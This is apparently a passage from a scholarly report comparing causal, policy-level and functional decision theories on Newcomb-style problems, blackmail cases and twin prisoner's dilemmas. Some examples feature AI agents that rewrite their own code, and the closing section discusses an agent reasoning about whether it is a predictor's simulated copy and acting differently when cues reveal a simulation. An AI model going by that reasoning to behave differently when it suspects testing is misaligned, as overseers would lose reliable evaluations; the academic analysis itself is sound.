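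The predictor's accuracy is a correlation in the existing population, while Δ is the effect of changing people's decision theory, so accuracy can be high even when Δ is zero. If age and education largely determined which theory people follow, a predictor that used only those two facts could be 99% accurate. Teaching someone a different theory would not change the forecast, so Δ would be zero. Policy-level causal decision theory also recommends two-boxing against this predictor, because Π has no arrow to the prediction and the agent gains $1,000 by setting the two-boxing policy.

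This affects the standard statements of the problem. In Jordan Howard Sobel's version, which Barnett quotes, the predictor may have relied on a gene that predetermines the agent's choice, or on a study of the agent's childhood. If the predictor read the gene itself, the policy had no influence on the prediction, and Barnett's theory should recommend taking both boxes instead of one. If the predictor runs a copy of the policy and is 99% accurate, Δ is 0.98.

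Sjölander compares theories that prescribe a single act for everyone, but he shows that a theory that randomises can sometimes do better. Suppose the predictor identifies the likelier of the two acts with 99% accuracy and always forecasts that one. Followers of a theory that has them take both boxes 49% of the time will then find the opaque box full 99% of the time and earn an average of $990,000 + $490 = $990,490.

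Sjölander also proves that, if people's beliefs are correct, causal decision theory never does worse than evidential decision theory as long as a person's theory affects their payoff only through their act. An arrow from the theory to the forecast violates this condition. Causal decision theorists can accept all of these results, as well as the outcome of assigning policies at random, because which theory is best to instil in a population does not determine which act a person should choose once their forecast is fixed.

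### Lesions and termites

The smoking lesion is the earlier smoking example with a lesion in place of the gene. The same distinction separates it from Newcomb's problem, since the lesion only shapes the agent's policy, whereas Newcomb's predictor reads it. The two problems can still have exactly the same probabilities. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that all of those people, and no one else, get cancer. Smoking is the policy of 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of those without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent, and cancer costs it $1,000,000. The figures for do(D) assume that the agent initially considers the two policies equally likely.

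| Operation | Newcomb: one box | Newcomb: both boxes | Lesion: abstain | Lesion: smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on D | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$10,000 | −$989,000 |
| do(D) | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$500,000 | −$499,000 |
| do(Π) | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$500,000 | −$499,000 |

An agent that conditions on its act, or sets its act, treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike, because the payoffs differ by a constant million dollars, which cannot affect the choice. An agent that sets its policy takes one box but smokes, because its policy influences the prediction but not the lesion. Its risk of cancer therefore stays at one half whatever its policy.

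Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show that he has not become an evidential theorist. In the first, smoking causes cancer, so one should abstain. In the second, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so one may as well smoke. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn says that a rational person in the third story would not have the desire and so would not smoke. He takes this story to have the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

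The modeler therefore has to decide whether a given part of the brain causes the policy or belongs to it. If the lesion were part of the system that implements the decision procedure, setting Π would also set the lesion, and the agent should abstain. Barnett thinks it is more natural to treat the lesion as an influence on the policy, but concedes that the general question of where to draw the line is difficult and "worryingly arbitrary". The question is easier for a program whose source code is a single file than for a brain.

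XOR blackmail is a harder test because it includes a real predictor. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is the case: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or".)

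Suppose she receives the letter. If she pays, it follows that there are no termites, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it follows that there are termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory therefore tells her to pay, although paying has no effect on termites. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The policies are worth

E[U | do(Π = pay)] = −$1,000,000t − $1,000(1 − t)

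E[U | do(Π = refuse)] = −$1,000,000t

Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − t). Her policy influences the prediction, and so determines whether she gets the letter when the house is sound or when it is infested, but it does not affect whether there are termites.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, introduced the original version, in which the agent is an AI system that trades on the stock market. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter demands $100 million. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it expects to lose

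0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million.

An agent that sets its policy reaches the right answer, which is to refuse to pay, only if it also ignores the letter. If the homeowner compares policies after conditioning on the letter, she will pay, just as an evidential theorist would, because given the letter, a homeowner whose policy is to pay certainly has no termites and one whose policy is to refuse certainly has them. The letter is an effect of both her policy and the termites, and conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. In the same way, someone who knows that the grass is wet and then learns that the sprinkler was off will conclude that it rained. So Barnett's theory needs its rule that the agent ignores what it observes after Π, as well as a graph with no arrow from Π to the termites. An agent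 that follows act-level causal decision theory refuses to pay even after conditioning on the letter, because it holds the probability of termites fixed while it compares its acts.

### Choosing a policy the agent already has

Barnett argues that an agent can choose its policy even if the policy is a piece of code that existed before the agent began to deliberate, when it may seem too late to choose it. A policy is only a collection of pairs, each consisting of a decision problem and an act, so an agent that is free to choose its act in a problem is also free to choose which pair its policy contains. An agent that chooses to one-box now is therefore choosing to have been the kind of agent that one-boxes.

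This reply shows that the act and the policy have to agree, but not that the agent's choice determines the policy. In a physical graph the influence runs the other way, since the code produces the deliberation that ends in the choice. However, act-level causal decision theory has a similar problem. If the code is deterministic, the past has already settled the act too, yet do(D) treats it as open. In both theories the agent sets a variable that has earlier causes, and in policy-level theory that variable comes earlier. Spohn could avoid the claim that agents control their past policies, because in his account deliberation reveals a commitment that the agent already had. But then the choice is evidence of the commitment, and causal theorists are not supposed to choose acts for what they reveal.

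A second objection is that the theory changes the problem. A causal agent that expected to meet a Newcomb predictor would turn itself into a one-boxer beforehand, but most causal theorists consider this irrelevant once the agent faces the boxes. Joyce says such an agent can only *wish* it had the one-boxer's options, but an agent that compares policies seems to treat those options as available. Barnett answers that the theory still recommends an act for the problem as stated, and that only its method of evaluating the act is new.

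This is correct, but Joyce would object to the method because it lets the contents of the box vary with the choice even after the predictor has closed it. Barnett cannot appeal to the wealth of one-boxers, because Barnett accepts Joyce's reply to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. The case rests on an intuition that a rational agent should take account of a forecast that reliably tracks whatever it chooses, and it gives two-boxers who don't share that intuition no further reason to adopt it.

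### How finely to divide policies

Barnett's third test comes from an example suggested by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year the gym offered a $100 discount to anyone who preregistered. The agent can't remember whether it did, and gives this a probability of *p*. If it preregistered, signing up now gains it $50, and if it didn't, signing up loses it $50. The expected value of signing is

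p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

So the agent should sign only if *p* is at least 0.5. But the best overall plan was to preregister and then sign, which gains $50. An agent that always carries out its part of the best plan signs whatever *p* is, which costs it $40 on average when *p* is 0.1.

Barnett avoids the result by counting two policies as different only if they differ in the act the agent is now deciding on. The available policies are then "sign" and "refuse", and the probability that the agent preregistered is *p* under both. Policy-level theory therefore gives the same answer as act-level theory. A critic could insist on dividing policies more finely, so that "preregister and sign" is one policy and "don't preregister but sign" is another. Barnett replies that because the agent is uncertain about what it did last year, it should treat that earlier act as independent of the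 policy it now controls.

The coarse division seems right for the gym, but uncertainty is a poor reason for it. Newcomb's agent is also uncertain whether the box is full, and Barnett doesn't conclude that the box is independent of the agent's policy. The correct graph depends on whether the procedure that is now deciding also produced last year's act. If the agent is a program whose code hasn't changed, and it decided whether to preregister by working out whether it would later sign, then last year's decision worked like a prediction of this year's. In that case, a policy of signing made preregistration more likely. If the agent preregistered or failed to for unrelated reasons, *p* is the same whatever its policy. The agent has to know something about its own history to tell which graph is correct.

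### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem to show that policy-level causal decision theory fails even when the predictor reads the agent's source code. A researcher has obtained an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 each unless the agent pays him $100 to deactivate it. These amounts are Barnett's, and the original ones are a million times larger. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the agent can modify itself to always refuse.

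An agent that would modify itself is safe if the researcher can foresee the modification from the original code. But an act-level causal agent treats the researcher's decision as independent of what it does now. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to him releasing the virus. Modifying itself is worth −$150*p*, because it would then refuse to pay and suffer the damage. Leaving itself unmodified is worth −$100*p*, because it would pay. So it doesn't modify itself, the researcher foresees this, and the agent loses $100.

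Soares and Fallenstein argue that evaluating policies instead of acts doesn't help. The researcher's forecast depends on a copy of the original code, and they hold that nothing the agent ever does causally affects that copy. In their version, an agent certain that its copy would decline the modification might pay $49 million to avoid being modified itself.

The example is meant to show that a causal agent cannot be relied on to repair its own decision theory. An agent that can rewrite itself will adopt a procedure that does well in predictor problems that begin after the rewrite, but it will keep losing in those that began before. Anyone who has the agent's original code can put the agent in a problem of the second kind.

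Barnett replies that they have put the policy in the wrong place. Barnett defines Π as the original source code, and the researcher's copy is an effect of it. Setting Π to a policy of modifying itself and refusing to pay changes what the researcher finds in the copy, so he never releases the virus.

| Location of Π | Modify and refuse | Don't modify, and pay |
|---|---|---|
| The running program, after the researcher has the code | −$150p | −$100p |
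| The original source code | $0 | −$100 |

Each calculation is correct for the variable it intervenes on. Soares and Fallenstein treat the agent as a program that is already running and can affect only what comes later. Barnett treats it as choosing what its code was from the beginning, and points out that the example assumes this code reflects the agent's eventual decision. If so, it is hard to see how the agent could modify itself while its copy declined to.

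Barnett's answer depends on the agent still following the procedure that the researcher obtained. If a programmer replaces the agent's code after the researcher has copied it, the earliest system that implements the agent's *present* procedure is the replacement, which has no influence on the stolen copy. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that in a Prisoners' Dilemma between an agent and its copy, anyone who can reprogram the agent after the copying should make it defect.

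The answer also fails if the researcher bases his forecast on something earlier than the code, such as knowing the programmer well enough to predict what she would write. The exception is her complete pseudocode, which already implements the procedure and so counts as Π. If he finds that, the agent should refuse to pay. If he finds only a note saying that she plans to build an agent with her favourite decision theory, the note is a common cause of the code and the forecast, as the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. Setting Π then has no effect on the researcher, and the agent again compares −$150p with −$100p, however accurate the forecast is.

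## Policies as outputs of an algorithm shared with the simulation

An agent that sets its policy can influence a forecast only if a chain of physical causes leads from the policy to the forecast. But two programs that run the same algorithm can be certain to act alike even when neither one's policy affects the other's. Several writers have therefore proposed that the agent should set the output of the shared algorithm instead of its act or its physical policy.

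### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent faces an opponent whose program comes from the same source code. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and each want money only for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the same payoffs as Lewis's version of the dilemma:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
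| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

MacDermott and colleagues add that the agent knows the code compiles into the same policy for both players (compiling turns source code into a program a machine can run). The agent can learn what that policy does only by deciding.

Let S be the source code, and let Π′ and D′ be the twin's policy and act. The physical graph has the arrows

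S → Π, S → Π′, Π → D, Π′ → D′, D → U, D′ → U

The intervention do(Π = π) cuts the arrow from S to Π and leaves the twin's policy as it was. If the twin cooperates with probability *c*, the two policies are worth

E[U | do(Π = cooperate)] = c × $1,000,000

E[U | do(Π = defect)] = c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

So an agent that sets its compiled policy defects. Its twin reasons in the same way, and each of them leaves with $1,000.

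MacDermott and colleagues trace this result to an ambiguity. A causal model has to specify, for each variable, how one measures it and how one intervenes on it. One way to set the agent's policy is to alter the compiled program on one machine, which does nothing to the other machine. Another is to suppose that the source code compiles differently wherever it runs. This second reading gives a logical graph, in which the twin's policy is downstream of the agent's:

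Π → D, Π → Π′, Π′ → D′, D → U, D′ → U

Setting Π to cooperation now makes both players cooperate, for $1,000,000, and setting it to defection makes both defect, for $1,000. The agent cooperates. (The twin could draw the same graph with the middle arrow reversed. The graph represents the problem from one player's point of view.)

A causal agent can also cooperate using the physical graph if we place its policy in the source code S, as Barnett does. Setting S changes both compiled programs, so Barnett's causal agent cooperates without any logical arrows. It defects only if the two programs have no common source.

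### From timeless to functional decision theory

Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it carries out. Yudkowsky argued for this with an example of two calculators that are about to do the same long multiplication. Suppose someone knows the physical state of both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. Seeing the first calculator's answer still tells them what the second will display. But in a causal graph, two variables that don't influence each other should be independent given full information about their common causes. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the answer itself, with an arrow to each display. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's copy of it correspond to the two calculators.

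The extra node represents the person's uncertainty about a mathematical result, not about the physical setup. Someone who could do the multiplication instantly would already know what both displays will show. An agent that is still deliberating has the same kind of uncertainty, because it doesn't yet know what its own procedure will return.

Soares and Fallenstein combined this idea with Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. In their graph of the twins' problem, the algorithm is a parent of both acts, and the agent sets the algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares then developed functional decision theory, which Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that a complete version would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

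Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a function and the systems that compute it *subjunctive dependence*. If two calculators both add 6,288 and 1,048, their displays depend subjunctively on the same sum, even if humans built one and aliens in a distant galaxy built the other. What a scribe copies from the display also depends on the sum, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if both calculators are pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other.

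### The formula, applied to Newcomb's problem

In this report's notation, a functional decision theorist chooses the act *d* that maximises

E[U | do(F(P, G, x) = d)]

The agent's decision function, F, takes as inputs the agent's probabilities P, its graph G and its observations *x*. G must contain a node for the output of F when F runs on G itself. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this circularity is harmless, because the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain a description of itself.

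The functional formula differs from the act-level formula, E[U | do(D = d), x], in two ways. The agent sets a mathematical variable instead of a physical one, and the observation x moves from the condition into the name of the node. An agent that sees a full box sets F(P, G, full), and an agent that sees an empty one sets F(P, G, empty). When comparing its options, neither agent assumes that it would have seen the same thing whatever F returned.

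Suppose that Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of the agent, and let C be what the copy does. The graph is

F → D, F → C, C → P, P → B, D → U, B → U

where P now stands for the prediction. If the agent sets F to "one-box", its body takes one box. The copy computes the same function on the same inputs, so it takes one box too. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99. If the agent sets F to "two-box", the copy takes both, and the probability is only 0.01. The two options are therefore worth $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent takes one box.

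An agent that can follow this argument will be nearly certain that it is about to take one box, and so about 99% certain that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still shouldn't take both, because it can imagine taking both only by imagining that F returns "two-box", in which case the copy would have taken both as well.

The values are the same as for an agent that sets its policy, because the predictor's copy is a physical effect of the policy. The two approaches can give different values when the forecast comes from something other than a copy. The table assumes a forecast that is 99% accurate for each act.

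| Source of the forecast | Agent sets its running program | Agent sets its source code | Agent sets the output of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the running program | One box | One box | One box |
| A second program compiled from the same source code | Both | One box | One box |
| A program that computes F, written with no knowledge of the agent | Both | Both | One box |
| A trait of the programmer that shaped the code | Both | Both | Both |

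Functional decision theory differs from Barnett's causal theory only when two systems compute the same function but neither descends from the other and they have no common source. This is rare among computer programs, which usually resemble each other because of copying. It may be less rare among reasoners in general. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could independently arrive at the same decision theory, much as they could discover arithmetic.

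### Supposing that a function returns what it does not return

A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If F returns "one-box", the statement "F returns two-box" is false in all possible circumstances, just as "6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159" is. Functional decision theory nevertheless requires the agent to work out what would happen if F returned "two-box".

This reasoning can't use classical logic, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Barnett bases an objection on this principle, known as the principle of explosion. Suppose act *a* leads to a better outcome than act *b*, so that F returns *a*. Then "F returns *b*" is a contradiction, and it implies that *b* would lead to any outcome at all, including one better than *a*'s, so the theory could recommend *b*.

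Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that uses proofs instead of graphs. It takes two programs as input, one describing the agent and one describing the environment. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome and each policy, checks whether the axioms of arithmetic prove that the environment returns this outcome if the agent returns this policy. It recommends the first policy with such a proof. If Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent perfectly, one-boxing provably yields $1,000,000. The proof itself has to establish that the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, so nobody has to mark the copy on a graph beforehand. The procedure is meant to define the best choice, but no computer could run it in full because it requires a way of telling whether a proof exists.

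Suppose this procedure evaluates a trivial agent, a program that always returns "Low". The policies High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return "Medium", so it also proves that *if* the program returns "Medium", the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it selects Medium as the best policy.

The procedure avoids the error when it evaluates itself. If it found a proof that it would not choose some policy, it could use the proof to show that the policy leads to the best outcome, and would then choose it. That would contradict the proof, so if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But this depends on the agent being the same procedure that evaluates it, and it doesn't extend to uncertain environments. There the agent would need probabilities conditional on choosing a policy that it won't choose. The statement that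 it chooses that policy is mathematically false, so there is no possible case in which it holds for the agent to condition on.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent only needs to answer questions such as how a particular predictor's forecast would differ if F returned a different output, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions.

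The analogy works best while the agent is undecided, because it then knows as little about F's output as mathematicians do about the conjecture. But a mathematician who assumes that the conjecture is false is exploring an open possibility, which is closer to conditioning than to intervening. An agent that conditioned on F's output would be using an evidential version of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a version and say that it lacks a definition of conditional probability for false logical statements.

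They also argue that act-level causal decision theory has no advantage here. A deterministic agent can physically perform only one act, yet the causal theorist asks it to imagine performing another. They compare imagining that the agent's act changes while its decision function stays the same to imagining that a sound calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048. This is a good answer to the complaint that functional theorists believe they control mathematics, because causal theorists also have to explain what they mean by control, but it is a weaker answer to Barnett. An intervention on an act may be impossible in a deterministic world, but the causal graph specifies exactly what else changes with the act, namely the descendants of D, while no comparable rule specifies what else changes with F.

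### Changing the function instead of its output

Barnett suggests avoiding contradictions by supposing that the agent uses a different function, rather than that a particular function has a different output. "The agent's decision function" can refer either to the particular function F, which could not have had a different output, or to whatever function the agent uses, which could have been a different one. On the second reading, cooperation with a twin follows from the ordinary assumption that the twin uses whichever function the agent uses.

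Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a similar idea, in which an agent works out how well it would do with each function on a list of alternatives, then acts as the best one would. But the predictor has studied the agent's actual function, which is not on the list. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts it *as if* it behaved like the alternative, which requires the same impossible supposition as before.

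This objection doesn't apply to Barnett's theory when the predictor has a copy, because the copy is an effect of the source code and would have been different if the code had been. But it does apply when the program was written independently, because replacing the agent's function doesn't change a program that wasn't derived from it.

The right suppositions seem obvious to someone reading about these problems, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes to the reader's position outside the problem. Someone outside can treat the problem as a function of the agent, try different agents, and see which does best. An agent inside the problem can't observe that function because it is only ever one agent. *Embedded Agency* also concludes that trying to learn the right suppositions by occasionally acting at random still gives wrong answers in some cases. For example, if a predictor has forecast the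 agent's usual behaviour, a random act teaches the agent what happens when it departs from its policy, not what would have happened under a different policy.

### Which other programs change with it

Each decision theory assigns a hypothetical world to every option, and the theories differ in how far that world departs from the real one. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), causal decision theory makes the smallest changes, evidential decision theory makes large ones, and functional decision theory falls in between. It is hard to specify where functional decision theory falls between the other two.

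The agent first has to recognise other instances of its algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it could do so if the other program were in a different programming language, or if someone had deliberately obscured the code. Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough. They imagine an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. It isn't a copy, but its act plainly depends on the agent's algorithm. With the twins' payoffs, the options are worth

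E[U | do(F = cooperate)] = 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

E[U | do(F = defect)] = 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000

Cooperation remains better as long as the opponent matches the agent more than 50.05% of the time, the same threshold Lewis found for an unreliable replica.

This calculation is easy because the opponent's program refers to the agent's algorithm, so the problem description specifies the arrow. Soares and Fallenstein point out that other programs are harder to place in the graph. An opponent may rely on a rough model of the agent, or may tend to match the agent's choices without ever having heard of it. An observed match rate of 80% doesn't show whether the opponent's action would change if the agent's did or would stay the same regardless.

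Small differences in what two agents want can also give them different decision functions. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion causes people to enjoy smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares model this with two utility functions, and therefore two decision functions, one for people with the lesion and one for people without it. The agent doesn't know which function it is running. If *p* is its probability of having the lesion, setting the output of the first function to "smoke" gains it *p* × $1,000 and doesn't change the probability of cancer, so it smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem is "badly confused", since it requires an agent that doesn't know its own desires, and they recommend that philosophers drop it.

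Similarity also matters when more agents are involved. In another of their examples, voting costs an agent $1,000, and she receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. If all ten know that everyone follows causal decision theory, nobody votes unless they already expect the rest to. Ten agents who follow functional decision theory and reason identically all vote, and each gains $999,000. But if even one of the ten reasons differently enough that her choice doesn't depend on the shared function, the other nine can't secure her vote by choosing their own output, and would need to estimate separately what she will do.

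The direction of a logical arrow can also matter. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows this, reasons that the agent will adapt to whatever he writes, and writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1. The agent earns less despite being the better predictor, because it treats the human's number as fixed and its own as the response. If the human's choice had depended on a forecast of the agent's choice, the agent could have done better by refusing to settle for 1.

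### Criticisms by MacAskill and Schwarz

The best-known example in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) is Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill the agent if it takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulated agent took the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect anyone's later predictions of it.

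A functional agent sets the output of F for the observation "there is a bomb on the left". If F returns "right", the agent practically always pays $100. If F returns "left", the predictor leaves the left box empty in all but one of 10²⁴ cases, and the agent pays nothing. Taking the left box is then better unless the agent values its life at more than

$100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

So the agent takes a box to save $100, even though it can see that the box will kill it. MacAskill objects that an agent that is certain of each option's outcome should choose the better option.

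Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder verdict of this kind. In one example, a blackmailer starts a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she forecasts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly forecasts payment 0.09% of the time, an agent that always refuses loses $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. They say the agent should refuse even after it receives the blackmail letter and knows that she has made a mistake, and should pay only if her error rate is above 0.1%. The same defence applies to Bomb, because an agent whose function returns "left" almost never finds a bomb there.

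This defence explains why one would want to build such an agent, but MacAskill can accept that and still deny that the agent chooses well when it faces the bomb. Bomb also tests updatelessness more than it tests shared algorithms. Policy-level causal decision theory gives the same verdict, since the predictor's simulation is an effect of the policy, but an agent that set F and also conditioned on seeing the bomb would pay the $100.

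MacAskill also objects that a Newcomb predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could just look at where people come from. Functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes, although many people's intuitions about the problem don't depend on the predictor's method. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, which excludes such cases. But MacAskill describes a series of intermediate cases in which a crude physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point the process starts to count as computing the agent's function, and the recommendation switches from two boxes to one, even if the forecast's accuracy hasn't changed.

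The 80% opponent doesn't remove this discontinuity. Functional decision theory can represent a weak dependence by adding noise, so its recommendations can vary smoothly with the strength of the dependence. But MacAskill asks whether there is any dependence on the function at all, and a noisy copy can have the same success rate as an accurate statistic about Scots.

He also denies that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. A foreign calculator might work like an ordinary one except that it displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Nothing inside the machine determines which function it computes. It computes a different function from the ordinary calculator if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in a different notation if the sign means "positive".

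There is a fairly good reply to this example. An agent only needs to know how the second display would differ if the sum were different, not whether the two machines run the same algorithm. Under either interpretation, the second display would be the first with the sign reversed. An opponent that always does the opposite of what the agent does is equally easy to handle. The reply doesn't help with the systems in MacAskill's series, because their connection to F is itself in doubt.

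The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a different kind of objection in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Functional decision theory therefore tells him to have children. A causal decision theorist in his place would not have children and would have a better life.

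Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory does best in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour in that problem. They acknowledge that fairness is hard to define, which matters for Schwarz's example. Suppose someone has a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The functional agent always loses and a causal agent may win, but they argue that the functional agent should be compared with a causal agent facing a copy of itself. By that standard, the causal decision theorist in Schwarz's example should have a father who followed causal decision theory, and such a father would probably have had no children. The reply is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. Without such a method, their claim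 to do best in all fair problems is hard to test.

Schwarz also argued that someone who wants to design a successful agent could use causal decision theory and make the agent care about others. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives its twin $1,000,000, so a causal agent will cooperate if it values a dollar for its twin at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. This may be good advice for a designer, but it doesn't help the agent in the dilemma, which wants only its own money.

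### Measuring a logical intervention

Randomised experiments can in principle reveal the effects of setting an act or a policy, but MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would do the same for a logical intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula takes the graph of subjunctive dependence as an input and doesn't include a method for constructing it.

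An experimenter could reproduce some of the logical graph's results by physical intervention. Replacing the source code before compilation changes both twins, and repeating this with randomly chosen programs would show that pairs of cooperators earn $1,000,000 each and pairs of defectors $1,000. These values match the logical graph's, but they come from intervening on a physical common cause. If someone else wrote the second program independently, replacing the agent's code doesn't change that program, and the experiment shows that defecting pays $1,000 more. The experimenter could replace both programs together to imitate a change in the function's output, but they would first have to decide which programs to replace, which is what the experiment was supposed to determine.

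## Uncertainty about being the simulated copy

An act-level causal agent, which intervenes only on its own act, may still have a reason to take one box. When the predictor runs a copy of the agent in a replica of the room, the same decision comes up twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes. An agent that can't tell which decision it is making can't be sure that the predictor has already decided whether to fill the opaque box. If the agent is the copy, taking one box will cause the predictor to put the million in the opaque box, without any influence running backwards in time.

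### The argument and its threshold

Let C be the copy's act and D the real agent's act. The causal graph is

Π → C, Π → D, C → P, P → B, D → U, B → U

The agent is about to set either C or D, and *p* is its probability that it is the copy. (A functional agent would set both at once.) Suppose for now that the predictor always fills the box to match the copy's act, and that both the copy and the agent want the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. The real agent's payoff then depends on who is choosing and on what the other one does:

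| | Agent is real, copy took one | Agent is real, copy took both | Agent is the copy, real agent will take one | Agent is the copy, real agent will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers argue that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. That holds only in the first two columns. In the last two, taking both boxes costs the real agent $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore the better act if

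p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

which means that *p* must exceed 1/1001, or just under 0.001. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be the copy or the real agent, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more.

Lowering the predictor's accuracy to 99% hardly changes the threshold. Suppose the errors occur after the copy has chosen, when the predictor sometimes wrongly fills the box or leaves it empty. If the copy takes only one box, the chance of a full box rises from 0.01 to 0.99. That increase is worth $980,000 in expectation, so the threshold becomes 1/981.

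*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the argument to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, among others. Aaronson restated it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), starting from how hard the prediction is. A person could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. Aaronson calls the predictor's task "you-complete" because reliable success requires a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the person.

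*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Neal finds it strange that earlier writers, including Lewis, described such simulations without noticing that the person deciding might be one. He argues that causal decision theory is right in every version of Newcomb's problem, recommending both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about people and one box if it simulates them. He also thinks that only simulation could predict people almost perfectly, since a choice can depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. On this view, the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is no evidence for evidential decision theory.

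### Whether the agent could be the copy

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious and has experiences just like the person's. If functionalism is false, the simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. In that case, anyone who is conscious would know that they are not the simulation, and Neal thinks they should treat the forecast like any other statistic and take both boxes.

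An agent that reasons this way does badly, however, because its copy goes through the same steps, concludes that it is conscious and therefore real, and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the real agent's opaque box empty. The real agent's conclusion is still true, so the bad result doesn't show that it made a mistake, and a two-boxer can say that the predictor has again rewarded bad reasoning. But the self-location argument requires only that the agent cannot rule out being the copy. A program that doesn't appeal to its own consciousness cannot rule this out if both runs receive the same inputs.

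The predictor also has to give the copy and the real agent the same inputs for its forecast to be reliable. If a sign in the simulated room revealed the simulation, the copy would take one box so that the predictor would put the million in the real box. The real agent would see no sign, infer that it was real, and take both boxes for $1,001,000, making the forecast wrong.

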